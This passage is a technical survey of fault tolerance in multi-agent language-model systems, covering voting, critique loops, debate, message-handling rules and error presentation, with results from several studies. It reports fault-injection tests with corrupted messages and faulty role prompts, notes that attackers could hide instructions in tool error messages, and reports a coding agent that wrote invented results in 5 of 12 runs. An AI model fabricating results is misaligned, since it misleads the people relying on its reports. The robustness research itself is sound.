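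Three adversaries out of seven is again more than a third, but this again does not contradict the theorem, because the agents can check a mathematical answer for themselves. The method's guarantee concerns the scores that agents assign, so its value depends on their judgement. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and keep its own mistake. They tested only one kind of adversary. With seven agents and six rounds, each question takes 91 model calls.

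Even when fewer than a third of the agents are faulty, a group can fail to agree if the models themselves have to carry out the protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number in which none had a stake. The groups did not agree reliably even without faulty members, and larger groups did worse, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise found failures well within the classical limit. Wrapping the agents in a conventional filtering algorithm restored agreement in fully connected groups. The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but a prompted model, unlike ordinary code, may not follow it consistently.

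## Critique loops and reviewing agents

Unlike a vote, which selects among answers that agents have already given, a critique loop can change an answer. The system may therefore reach a correct answer that no agent proposed at first, but it may also lose a correct answer it already had.

### What one round of review does

A typical loop has four parts. A generator writes an answer, a judge accepts or rejects it, a refiner rewrites a rejected answer, and a stopping rule ends the cycle, usually when the judge accepts or after a set number of rounds. Five rates determine the effect of one round:

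- e is the share of the generator's answers that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.
- r is the share of those rejected wrong answers that the refiner puts right.
- a is the share of right answers that the judge rejects by mistake.
- b is the share of those rejected right answers that the refiner spoils.

A wrong answer becomes right only if the judge rejects it and the refiner repairs it, which happens with probability dr. A right answer becomes wrong with probability ab. Therefore:

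New error rate = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)ab

The round helps if edr is greater than (1 − e)ab, meaning that the repairs outnumber the new mistakes.

Two calculations with invented numbers show how a critique loop can lower or raise the error rate. In the first, the worker in the sales example gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge rejects 70% of the wrong figures, and the refiner corrects 80% of those, which leaves 88 wrong. The judge also rejects 10% of the 800 right figures, and the refiner spoils 30% of those, which adds 24 errors. The error rate falls from 20% to 11.2%.

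Now the designer gives the worker a better model, so that it gets only 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and keeps the same judge and refiner. About 9 of the 20 errors remain, but the loop changes about 29 of the 980 right answers to wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.8%. With this judge and refiner, a single round raises the error rate whenever the worker's own error rate is below ab/(dr + ab), or about 5%.

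In both illustrations, the loop releases the refiner's version without checking it. If the judge reviews each new version and the loop ends only when it accepts one, the final error rates are 8.0% and 1.8%, provided the five rates stay the same on every attempt. The second loop then corrects slightly more answers than it spoils, because the judge catches most of the answers that the refiner spoiled. A real judge might approve a change too readily after asking for it. Extra rounds also can't fix wrong answers that the judge accepts on its first review, which make up 6% of all answers in the first illustration.

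A long exchange is not good evidence of careful checking. When Huang and colleagues injected errors into Camel's programming conversations, conversations that produced working programs averaged 8.89 rounds, while those that produced faulty ones averaged 11.57. Harder problems probably take more rounds and lead to faulty programs more often.

The detection rate d depends on the judge's ability, the model it runs on, and the wording of the answer. A judge that runs on the generator's model may miss the same mistakes, for the reasons that limit voting. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a system noticed an error in a program that had no comments, but accepted the faulty code when a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected. They report that such comments could mislead all six systems they studied.

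### A loop around a damaged plan

Table-Critic, the system for answering questions about tables, has all the parts of this model. When Jia and colleagues damaged its plans, it scored above 89% for robustness with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, while MetaGPT scored as low as 43.84%. They attribute the difference to the loop, in which the judge can reject a bad result and send it for repair.

They also conclude that iterative designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to fail. This figure appears to come from the gap of about 45 points between the two scores. The two systems had different tasks, so the figure does not measure the share of faults that a loop repaired. Table-Critic's generator might also ignore an impossible plan and answer directly from the table, leaving the judge nothing to repair.

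Running Table-Critic on the same questions without its judge would distinguish between these explanations. The closest evidence in the study comes from a different fault. When the researchers ordered the judge to trust the generator, the score with GPT-5 collapsed. This suggests that the judge is important to the system, but it does not show how much of the protection against bad plans comes from it.

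### Adding a Challenger or an Inspector

Huang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they added reviewing to existing systems and kept the tasks the same. Their Challenger method adds text to every agent's role prompt that encourages the agent to question what it receives. Their Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages between the others, checks them and corrects any errors it finds.

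They tested both on programming problems, using Self-collaboration and Camel to represent the weaker linear and flat structures. The table gives the percentage of problems Self-collaboration solved.

| Condition | No reviewing added | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role prompt (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
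| Corrupted messages (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The widely quoted recovery of "up to 96.4%" comes from the middle row and is for Self-collaboration. The faulty role prompt lowered that system's score by 32.9 points, and the two methods together restored 31.7 of them. With corrupted messages, they recovered 93% of the loss. Huang and colleagues report that the methods also improved Camel's results under faults.

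Either defence alone produced most of the recovery. The Challenger alone restored 83% of the loss from the faulty prompt and 88% of the loss from corrupted messages, while the Inspector alone restored 95% and 76%. The test has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and adding the Challenger to the Inspector gained about one problem in the middle row. The researchers had modelled the Inspector on message corruption and the Challenger on the rewriting of role prompts. Each defence restored more of the loss from the fault it was not modelled on, but the researchers draw no conclusion about which defence suits which fault.

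The Challenger changes only the wording of the prompts, so it counts as prompt-level tolerance, but it works only if the model can find the error and the structure lets the agent act on it. This makes the sources of tolerance harder to separate. Self-collaboration already passed the coder's program to a tester, so the instruction to challenge may have made better use of an existing review step.

Neither method clearly hurt performance when no agents were faulty. The Challenger's score was 1.6 points lower in that case, a difference of two to three problems, which false alarms or chance could explain. The tests did not include a faulty Inspector, which could corrupt every message in the system.

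### When an injected error improves the result

Huang and colleagues occasionally saw gains from injected errors in MAD, Camel and AgentVerse. All but one of these gains came from corrupting messages, and the other came from rewriting a role prompt. The largest gain with GPT-4o was 4.2%, for MAD on programming. The other tasks were small, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The first of their two explanations is that an obvious error triggers a review that also repairs a less obvious one. In a Camel conversation about calculating Fibonacci numbers, the researchers injected an error below an existing mistake in the program's first case. The second agent pointed out only the injected error, but the first agent corrected both when it rewrote the code. In terms of the loop model, the injected error increased the chance that the judge would reject a program that was already wrong.

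This effect may also explain why MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD all performed better when the researchers raised the share of corrupted lines in a faulty message from 40% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the errors had become noticeable enough for other agents to ask for corrections.

The second explanation applies to debates, where agents that share a model may repeat the same arguments without making progress, and a large error can move the discussion away from those arguments. Both explanations imply that the system did not fully use its ability to correct itself in the clean runs. A system may therefore survive a fault because the fault triggered a check that should have happened anyway.

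### Debate without a judge

Many debates have no judge. The agents answer independently, read each other's answers, revise their own for several rounds and then vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote, which the agents could have held at the start.

Their mathematical model resembles an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer. (Formally, the numbers of balls are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the agent's uncertainty about the answer.)

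Suppose each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and on average three of them are right. Its urn then holds six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. Four right answers would have raised the share to 70% and two would have lowered it to 50%, but over many debates the rises and falls cancel out. In general, an urn with A balls has a share p of right ones, and the agent reads n answers, each with an average chance q of being right. The expected new share is

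(Ap + nq) ÷ (A + n)

This equals p whenever q equals p. An agent's accuracy in this model is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, so discussion does not change expected accuracy, however many rounds it lasts. In the loop model's terms, repairs and new mistakes balance exactly.

Discussion can still change the accuracy of the final vote. A majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion, but only 66.7% of the time after one round. After that round, all five urns hold the same balls, so the agents' chances of being right rise and fall together, and the group loses some of the independence that makes voting useful.

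### What the tests on small models found

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. Five copies of a model either voted without debating or debated for two, three or five rounds. In the debates, each agent read all the other answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them. The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks.

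| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Much of voting's lead over debate comes from arithmetic. With Qwen, voting got 99% of the arithmetic problems right, while the debate setting that did best overall got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two scored nearly the same, with 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. With Llama, voting stayed about two points ahead of the debates on those six.

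The agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The arithmetic results fit the theorem less well. After three rounds in which every Qwen agent read all the answers, the group was right on 67% of the problems, while an agent working alone averaged 81%. This suggests that discussion led agents to abandon right answers more often than to correct wrong ones.

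The finding held in a smaller check with a 32-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics, voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on a test of common-sense inference. When the agents were given different professional roles, voting scored higher on mathematics (93.7% to 89.0%), but the best debate scored higher on medical questions (84.2% to 82.4%).

### Where the martingale argument stops

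The theorem requires an agent's belief in the right answer to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read each other, but not generally for a weak agent that reads answers from stronger ones. Choi and colleagues do prove a related result for a weighted average across mixed groups.

In the model, an agent also gives equal weight to every answer, whatever the argument behind it. The urn does not represent a reviewer finding a flaw in a calculation, running a program or repeating a database lookup. The theorem therefore applies to agents that pool opinions, and does not show that checking evidence is useless.

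Choi and colleagues demonstrate this limit with variants of debate. In one, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. A deployed system could not use this rule because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result shows how much a group could gain if agents never abandoned correct answers. Two practical variants used the majority answer in place of the correct answer. One let agents keep an answer that matched the majority, and the other made them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds of debate, both averaged about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the 76.9% from a vote on the agents' initial answers.

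Later papers mostly accept the theorem and look for ways to break its symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents attach a confidence score to each answer. If confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right, and agents weight answers by it, expected accuracy rises from round to round. The paper also recommends more varied agents, which raises the chance of success at the start but leaves the martingale intact. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, in which each agent assesses what it has read, and trains models so that this assessment favours the truth. Both proofs assume that agents have some signal of correctness, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

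*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. Hu and colleagues treat the other agents' answers as evidence about the hidden concepts behind a question. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent learns from another agent's answer.

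The choice of model also matters. *When Debate Helps* (October 2026) found that debate gained little over voting with Qwen2.5-3B, but the same procedure produced a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Debate helped more when the agents' first answers included more correct ones that the vote had failed to select. It also beat voting in a varied group of agents made by small random changes to a model's weights, although on some questions the group lost a correct answer that one agent had given at the start. *Debate or Vote* tested models from 2024, so its results may underestimate how much current models gain from debate.

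### Losing a correct minority view

The average can hide debates in which agents talk each other out of a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, describes a possible case. The paper compares five ways of organising Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 100 prediction-market questions, with web search disabled. One question was whether the price of crude oil would reach $100 in April. The market had put the chance at 59%, and the price did reach $100.

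| Arrangement | Forecast probability |
|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | 85% |
| Independent agents, averaged | 58% |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 55% |
| Agents revising until they agree | 15% |
| Peer-critique debate | 12% |

The researchers attribute the two low forecasts to pressure to agree, which they had predicted would suppress minority views. They infer this from comparing the arrangements, but each arrangement used its own agents, so the three debaters may all have started with low forecasts, leaving no correct minority to suppress. The researchers have published the full record of every run, and the debaters' first forecasts would show whether this happened.

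The case is also extreme, as one of the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Debate scored 0.170 and independent agents 0.159. The oil question alone accounts for about 0.006 of that 0.011 difference. No difference between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers estimate that confirming a gap like this one would take roughly 1,900 to 2,500 questions. Costs differed more clearly, at $0.23 per question for debate and $0.10 for independent agents.

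Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that review can miss a correct answer held by a minority of agents, in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. They separated school mathematics questions that most agents got right from those that most got wrong but at least one got right. They then compared three ways of choosing the final answer: a judge that read the agents' full reasoning, a solver that worked the problem out again, and AgentAuditor, which found the steps where the agents' reasoning diverged and had a judge compare only the next few steps of each branch.

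| Method | Right majorities kept | Wrong majorities corrected | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 61% |
| Solver | 76.9% | 34.7% | 40% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 4% |

The last column shows how often the majority must be wrong on such questions before the method does better than a vote. It applies the loop formula to these rates, with dr as the share of wrong majorities corrected and ab as the share of right majorities lost. The plain judge overturns so many right answers, and adopts so few correct minority answers, that it would help only if the majority were usually wrong. The rates probably describe contested questions, because the plain judge's accuracy over the whole benchmark was within about two points of a majority vote.

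Plain judges may not be weak on every task. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the plain judge corrected 72.7% of wrong majorities and AgentAuditor corrected 81.8%, but these percentages would fit a sample of only 11 questions. AgentAuditor's advantage also has two possible causes, because Yang and colleagues both narrowed what the judge read and trained it on examples in which the size of the majority did not indicate which answer was correct. AgentAuditor chooses among the agents' existing lines of reasoning, so it needs at least one agent to have reasoned correctly.

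## Fixed rules for handling messages

Code that compares identifiers or measures elapsed time gives the same result for the same input, whereas a reviewing agent may judge the same message differently on two occasions. Such code also needs very little computation, so it is a natural first defence against faults in the form and delivery of messages.

### One message through a handler

A harness could run the following procedure whenever one agent writes to another. The limits of three attempts, 60 seconds and ten hops are examples. A message's hop count is its position in a chain of messages that each reply to the one before.

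To send a message, the system gives it a new identifier and a hop count, then stores a copy. It delivers the stored copy and waits up to 60 seconds for a reply. If a reply arrives in that time, the system returns it to the sender. Otherwise, it delivers the same copy again, up to three times in total. If the third delivery also gets no reply within 60 seconds, the system returns the message "no reply from the receiver".

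receive(m):
  6  if m names a different receiver, discard it
  7  if the log contains m's identifier, return the reply saved there
     (wait for it if necessary)
  8  if a required field is missing or has the wrong type,
     return an error that names the field
  9  if m's hop count is above 10, stop and alert the operator
 10  write m's identifier to the log
 11  run the agent; for each action it requests:
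 12      log the request, with a key made from m's identifier
         and the step number
 13      perform the action, sending the key to the tool
 14      log the result and the agent's state (a checkpoint)
 15  log the reply and return it
```

| Lines | Rule | Faults it handles |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | Deadline and resending | Lost message, late message, receiver that has stopped working |
| 6 | Recipient filter | Broadcast amplification, message that returns to its sender |
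| 7 and 10 | Duplicate check | Message storm, extra copy from a resend |
| 8 | Schema check | Broken format, missing field, wrong data type |
| 9 | Cycle limit | Agents that keep answering each other without finishing |
| 11–15 | Keys and checkpoints | Crash partway through, repeated action |

Suppose the worker in the sales example sends "4.2 million" to the verifier and the network loses the message. After 60 seconds, the harness delivers the stored copy. It doesn't have the worker's model write the message again, because the duplicate check would miss a reworded copy with a new identifier.

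A system that resends messages also needs a duplicate check, because the recipient may already have the first copy. For example, if the verifier needs 90 seconds to check the figure, a second copy arrives while it is still working. Line 10 has already logged the identifier, so line 7 detects the duplicate and the verifier does the work only once.

Actions outside the system need more care. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) warns that a timeout does not prove that an action failed. Suppose the verifier emails its report to the manager and the harness crashes before line 14. After a restart, the log contains a request without a result, and the harness cannot tell whether the email went out. It sends the logged request again with the same key, and a mail service that keeps a record of keys will not send a second email. If a tool does not support keys, the harness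 has to check whether the action went through before it retries.

The cycle limit is the crudest of these rules. It applies equally to two agents stuck in a loop and two making slow progress, so a low limit would end some long but useful critique loops.

### Retries and checkpoints in deployed systems

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product that uses several of these rules. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel. Restarting a long run from the beginning was expensive and frustrated users, so the engineers built the system to resume from where an error occurred. They used retry logic and regular checkpoints. They also took a less rigid approach, telling the agent when a tool was failing and letting it adapt, which they report worked surprisingly well.

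The lead agent also saves its plan to external memory, because the system truncates the agent's context when it exceeds 200,000 tokens. Subagents can store their results as files and send the lead agent a reference, so the content isn't rewritten at each handover. When Anthropic published the account, the lead agent still waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

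Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a later service for long-running agents. Its first version kept the harness, the log and the workspace in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also could not tell from the event stream whether a failure came from a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a failed container.

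The redesigned service keeps the log outside both the harness and the container. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log records every model call, tool call and result. Ordinary code preserves this record, so if a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which decides whether to try again in a new container.

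These accounts show what engineers found necessary. They do not compare failure rates with and without the safeguards, so they do not show how much each safeguard contributes.

### MetaGPT's message filters

Jia and colleagues measured how well such rules work in MetaGPT, the simulated software company. Its agents subscribe to messages from relevant roles, and its code removes duplicates and detects cycles. They injected message storms, message cycles and broadcast amplification. For each fault, they recorded how often a protective behaviour started, how often it resolved the fault, and how often the task then succeeded.

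The filters resolved every injected communication fault. MetaGPT's robustness score stayed above 93%, and the few remaining failures may be ordinary variation between runs. The rules also resolved every context length violation.

These results come from MetaGPT alone, the only one of the three systems that allowed these faults. All three faults involve extra or misdirected messages, not missing ones. The storm consisted of exact copies, the easiest duplicates to detect. The researchers did not run MetaGPT with the filters switched off, so it is unclear how many tasks would have failed without them. Some agents might have ignored the extra copies anyway.

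### Malformed tool calls

Code and the model divide the work in a similar way when an agent calls a tool. If the call is missing a bracket, a parser rejects it and the harness returns an error, but the model usually has to write the corrected call.

Jia and colleagues tested three faults in tool calls: a broken format, a wrong value and the wrong tool. In all three systems, automatic retries and parsers, which they class as architectural protection, started in at least 85% of cases and always corrected the immediate fault. MetaGPT and Table-Critic had robustness scores above 90% for broken formats and wrong values.

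A parser cannot explain all of this. Swapped map coordinates have the right format, so something else must have revealed the mistake, perhaps an implausible result from the tool. The success rate after a local repair was also much lower in some cases, with the lowest just over 61%. Jia and colleagues attribute such gaps to damage that remains after the repair, such as lost context.

They attribute Camel's lower scores to a lack of comparable error handling. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that Camel corrected every fault it responded to. Some of the later failures could instead be on tasks that Camel had solved by luck in the clean run.

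Even when nobody deliberately injects tool errors, they can cause many failures. In *MASLab*, a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the OWL system on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. With GPT-4.1, OWL failed on 66% of the tasks. Tool-use errors accounted for 45.0% of those failures and wrong final answers for 36.7%.

### How an error reaches the model

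If the model has to write the correction, how the error is presented to it can matter as much as detecting the error. After a failed call, the model can repeat the call, change it, or stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues tested how the presentation of an error affects this choice in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their software produces identical output on every rerun, so random variation cannot explain why a model responds differently when the same failure is presented differently.

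A harness normally adds the error to the conversation as the result of the tool call. Repeating the call is the right response to a temporary error, but in the first experiment, five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases when the error appeared this way. The same five models chose the right action almost every time when the failed call was removed from the conversation and described in a note added to the user's request. Leaving the error in place and adding one sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed, also helped five of the six.

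The note had a serious side effect in Llama models, which kept calling a tool after errors that no retry could fix, such as a refusal of access. Llama-3.1-8B never stopped in 60 cases, even when the note ended with an order not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note came in a new user message after the failed call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern in a second experiment:

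| What the model reads | Llama-3.3-70B stops after an error it cannot fix |
|---|---|
| The error as an ordinary tool result | 95% |
| A note with guidance, and no record of the failed call | 2% |
| The failed call and its result, followed by the same note in a new user message | 100% |

For the other models, keeping or removing the failed call made almost no difference on average. The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. For both models tested this way, keeping the failed call and adding a new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points over the ordinary tool result.

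Woo and colleagues then built this presentation into the software that runs the models, using text-matching rules to recognise and classify errors. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with failing tools, the change raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

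The matching rules limited the benefit because they supplied the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A client program given the exact fault the researchers had injected did better by another 16.8 and 18.5 points. A message handler often has the reason for a rejection available, so it should pass the reason on, as line 8 does by naming the faulty field.

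An explicit error can lead to a silent failure. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access, so the correct response was to report the problem. The agent did so in all 12 runs with the new presentation, but wrote a file of invented results in 5 of 12 runs without it.

The experiments covered single agents and failed tool calls, and it remains untested whether a rejected message from another agent has the same effect. The approach also carries a security risk because it copies text from a tool into a user message. A model may give user messages more authority than tool output, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error message.

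### When a rule rejects usable work

Rules can also cause failures. AgentVerse, one of the systems in the *MASLab* comparison, begins by asking a model to choose a set number of agents and list them in a fixed format. If the program cannot read the list, the run cannot continue. Huang, Ye and colleagues examined AgentVerse's failed runs with Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, on three benchmarks.

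| Benchmark | Wrong final answer | Format error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.56% | 57.44% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.11% | 52.89% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 79.66% | 22.34% |

The last row adds up to 102%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. On the other two benchmarks, more than half of the failures were formatting errors, where the system produced no answer to judge. Larger Qwen models did not show the same sharp drop in performance on MMLU-Pro, and current models probably make fewer such errors.

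A better model does not help if the rule itself is too narrow. The same researchers scored AgentVerse on MATH using Llama-3.3-70B. It scored 79.0% when a language model extracted each final answer and compared it with the correct one, but only 25.6% under a common text-matching rule. The model-based method agreed with human judgement more than 98% of the time, compared with 65% for the best text-matching rule, so the common rule probably lost most of those points by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. An agent that used such a rule to check another agent's work would reject many correct answers.

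A system can handle occasional formatting errors by asking the model to send the message again. If a model breaks the format in 5% of messages and a task needs ten messages, about 40% of runs contain at least one rejected message. Allowing one retry per message reduces the share of runs that fail to about 2.5%. This estimate assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, so it doesn't apply to a model that consistently misunderstands the format and will fail again.

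A more tolerant parser is another option, but when MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi system, repaired malformed replies, more coinciding errors entered the vote. Strict rules seem most useful where a program will act directly on a field, such as a payment amount. They are harder to justify for text that only another model will read.

### Messages that pass every check

The opposite problem is a damaged message that the rules accept. Zhou and colleagues counted how often this led to a silent failure. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 were silent, or 20.7%. The rate depended strongly on the fault:

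| Fault | Share of its failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Corrupted evidence | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

Missing parts caused 69.6% of the silent failures. The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the mix of injected faults and excludes about a third of the failures because their records were incomplete.

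Some of these failures occur because a rule is missing, and adding one could prevent them. For example, a schema check can reject a message that lacks a required field. However, it will still accept a second-quarter figure labelled as third-quarter, an error that can be detected only by comparing the message with another source.

### Resending messages and rechecking evidence

In a separate study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested protections for both kinds of fault. Execution protection resends missing requests and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks that the required information is present and consistent, and fetches it again if it is not.

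| Fault | Success without protection | Success with the matching protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | 100% (execution) |
| Duplicated message | 0% | 100% (execution) |
| Part of the evidence missing | 55.6% | 100% (evidence) |
| Corrupted identity information | 50.0% | 100% (evidence) |
| Old evidence delivered again | 100% | No room for improvement |

Without protection, 106 runs failed. Execution protection recovered 72 of them (67.9%) and evidence protection recovered the other 34 (32.1%), with no overlap. These counts fit a design with 36 runs per fault. Without protection, every run with a lost or duplicated message failed, while about half of the runs with damaged evidence succeeded. The split therefore reflects which faults were chosen and how often each caused a failure, and doesn't show that execution protection is twice as valuable.

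Resending a message does not restore a field that the sender's copy also lacks, and checking evidence does not undo a repeated action. The two protections cover different faults, so a system that faces both kinds needs both.

Perfect recovery also depended on the tasks. On the Reddit-style forum, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when part of the evidence was missing, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was corrupted. Runs without faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the protection removed the measured harm of the faults but could not help with tasks that the agents failed even without them. The system fetched new evidence in every faulted run and used it in 88.9% of them.

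Recovery requires an undamaged source. Rereading the original page can correct an error, but forwarding the same corrupted evidence repeats it. In a further test of the Sequential chain, the two protections together rescued all 18 runs when corruption affected only the first handoff, but none when it also affected the newly fetched evidence. Flat's spare path still rescued all 18 runs in the second case, but no longer did so when the fault reached that path too.

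A system can fetch the evidence again in every run or only when a check fails. In clean runs, fetching only after a failed check saved two web requests per run, a reduction of 15.4% under Sequential and 13.3% under Flat. Task success and the number of model calls did not change. Since model calls usually cost far more than web requests, the financial saving is probably small.

Both methods fetched new evidence whenever the tested faults required it, but they could differ on a fault that the check misses. If a message has every required field and its wrong sales figure contradicts nothing else in it, the conditional method does not query the database again. Constant rechecking would at least give the system a second figure to compare.

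## What prompts can and cannot protect

Fixed rules cannot detect when a message makes no sense, but a designer can use a role prompt to tell the agent's model how to respond. The designer can state where each agent's job ends, show examples of good output, permit the agent to question what it receives, or instruct it to ask when a request is unclear. In one system, the Challenger text that Huang and colleagues added to role prompts recovered more than 80% of the loss that a faulty agent caused.

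The prompt can also fail. An agent has no second copy of its instructions to compare with the first, so a mistake in the prompt can damage both the agent's work and the instructions meant to catch bad work.

### Blurred roles

Jia and colleagues tested role ambiguity, a fault that combines conflicting roles in one prompt. Robustness scores ranged from 79% to 91% in Table-Critic, 61% to 70% in Camel and 24% to 32% in MetaGPT.

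The logs contain several kinds of recovery. Some agents carried on with their original role as if nothing had changed. An agent could also work out its intended job from the examples in its own prompt. This suggests that examples are an easy-to-add safeguard, although the researchers did not run the same prompts without them. In other runs, the confused agent produced bad output and another agent compensated for it.

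Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's high score to its critique loop, which MetaGPT's fixed sequence lacks. The type of task may also have contributed. Any Table-Critic agent that has the question and the table can attempt an answer, even if it confuses judging with answering. MetaGPT's roles each produce something different, such as a design or a program, so an agent that does the wrong job may leave the next one without the input it needs.

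The paper also gives success rates for prompt-level tolerance under this fault. It counts prompt-level tolerance as active in 100% of these runs because the fault changes the prompt, and the success rates are identical to the overall robustness scores. They therefore show how often the systems succeeded despite a damaged prompt, not how often the wording of a prompt prevented a failure.

### Requests that are vague or contradict themselves

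A defect in the user's request does more harm, because every agent works from that request. With contradictory or vague instructions, MetaGPT's robustness score was at most 13.7%, and Table-Critic's was between 17% and 41%. The critique loop probably helps less here because the judge has to compare each answer with a defective request.

Part of this loss has little to do with fault tolerance. HumanEval, the benchmark used for MetaGPT, normally grades a program by running a fixed set of tests. If the injection removes the sort order from the request, a program that sorts customers by name is a reasonable response, but it fails if the tests expect a different order. No role prompt can restore a detail that is missing from the whole system, so the score partly measures how much information the injection destroyed.

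Contradictions are different because an agent can still see both conflicting requirements. Some agents in the logs noticed the conflict, and others recognised that a request was too vague, but the system gave them no way to ask the user. Jia and colleagues describe these as cases in which the model's reasoning succeeded but the architecture failed.

Suppose the manager in the sales example asks for "third-quarter sales, April to June", but the company's financial year starts in January, so April to June is the second quarter. The worker notices the contradiction but can send output only to the verifier. If it writes a question, the harness delivers the question to the verifier in place of the expected figure. The verifier has at most the same contradictory request, so it cannot answer. One of them will probably pick a quarter, and nothing in the resulting figure will show the manager that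 there was a choice.

Adding "ask when you are unsure" to the worker's prompt does not solve this problem, and could even lower the success rate by replacing a guess that might have been right with a question that nobody answers. For the instruction to work, the worker needs a tool that sends questions to the user, and the harness has to pause the run until the user replies, then pass the reply to every agent that received the original request. The systems in the experiment offered little such support. In most, architectural protection never started in response to a contradictory request. The exception was MetaGPT with GPT-5, where it started in 18% of runs.

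If nobody is available to answer, the worker's prompt can at least require it to choose one reading and state it, so that the report gives sales "for July to September". The manager may still have the wrong figure, which counts as a failure of the three agents, but can see which quarter it covers.

### Better prompts against a better structure

Cemri and colleagues compared prompt wording with system structure more directly. After compiling MAST, their taxonomy of failures, they tried to repair two systems, once by improving the prompts and once by changing the topology.

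One system was a mathematics set-up in AG2, an open-source framework for agents that converse. A student agent and an assistant that could run Python code worked on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of deliberately altered school mathematics questions. The improved prompt had a clearer structure and a new section on verifying the answer. The new topology had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. The researchers ran each version six times.

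The other was ChatDev, the simulated software company. The researchers had noticed junior agents ending discussions too early, so they rewrote the role prompts to let only senior agents end them. They also instructed the verifying agents to look for unusual inputs that might break the program. The topology change turned a one-way sequence into a cycle, which ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews, or when the cycle reached a maximum number of rounds. ChatDev was tested on HumanEval and on ProgramDev, a set of 32 requests for small programs such as a chess game.

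| System and benchmark | Original | Better prompts | New topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, GSM-Plus | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, GSM-Plus | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, ProgramDev | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

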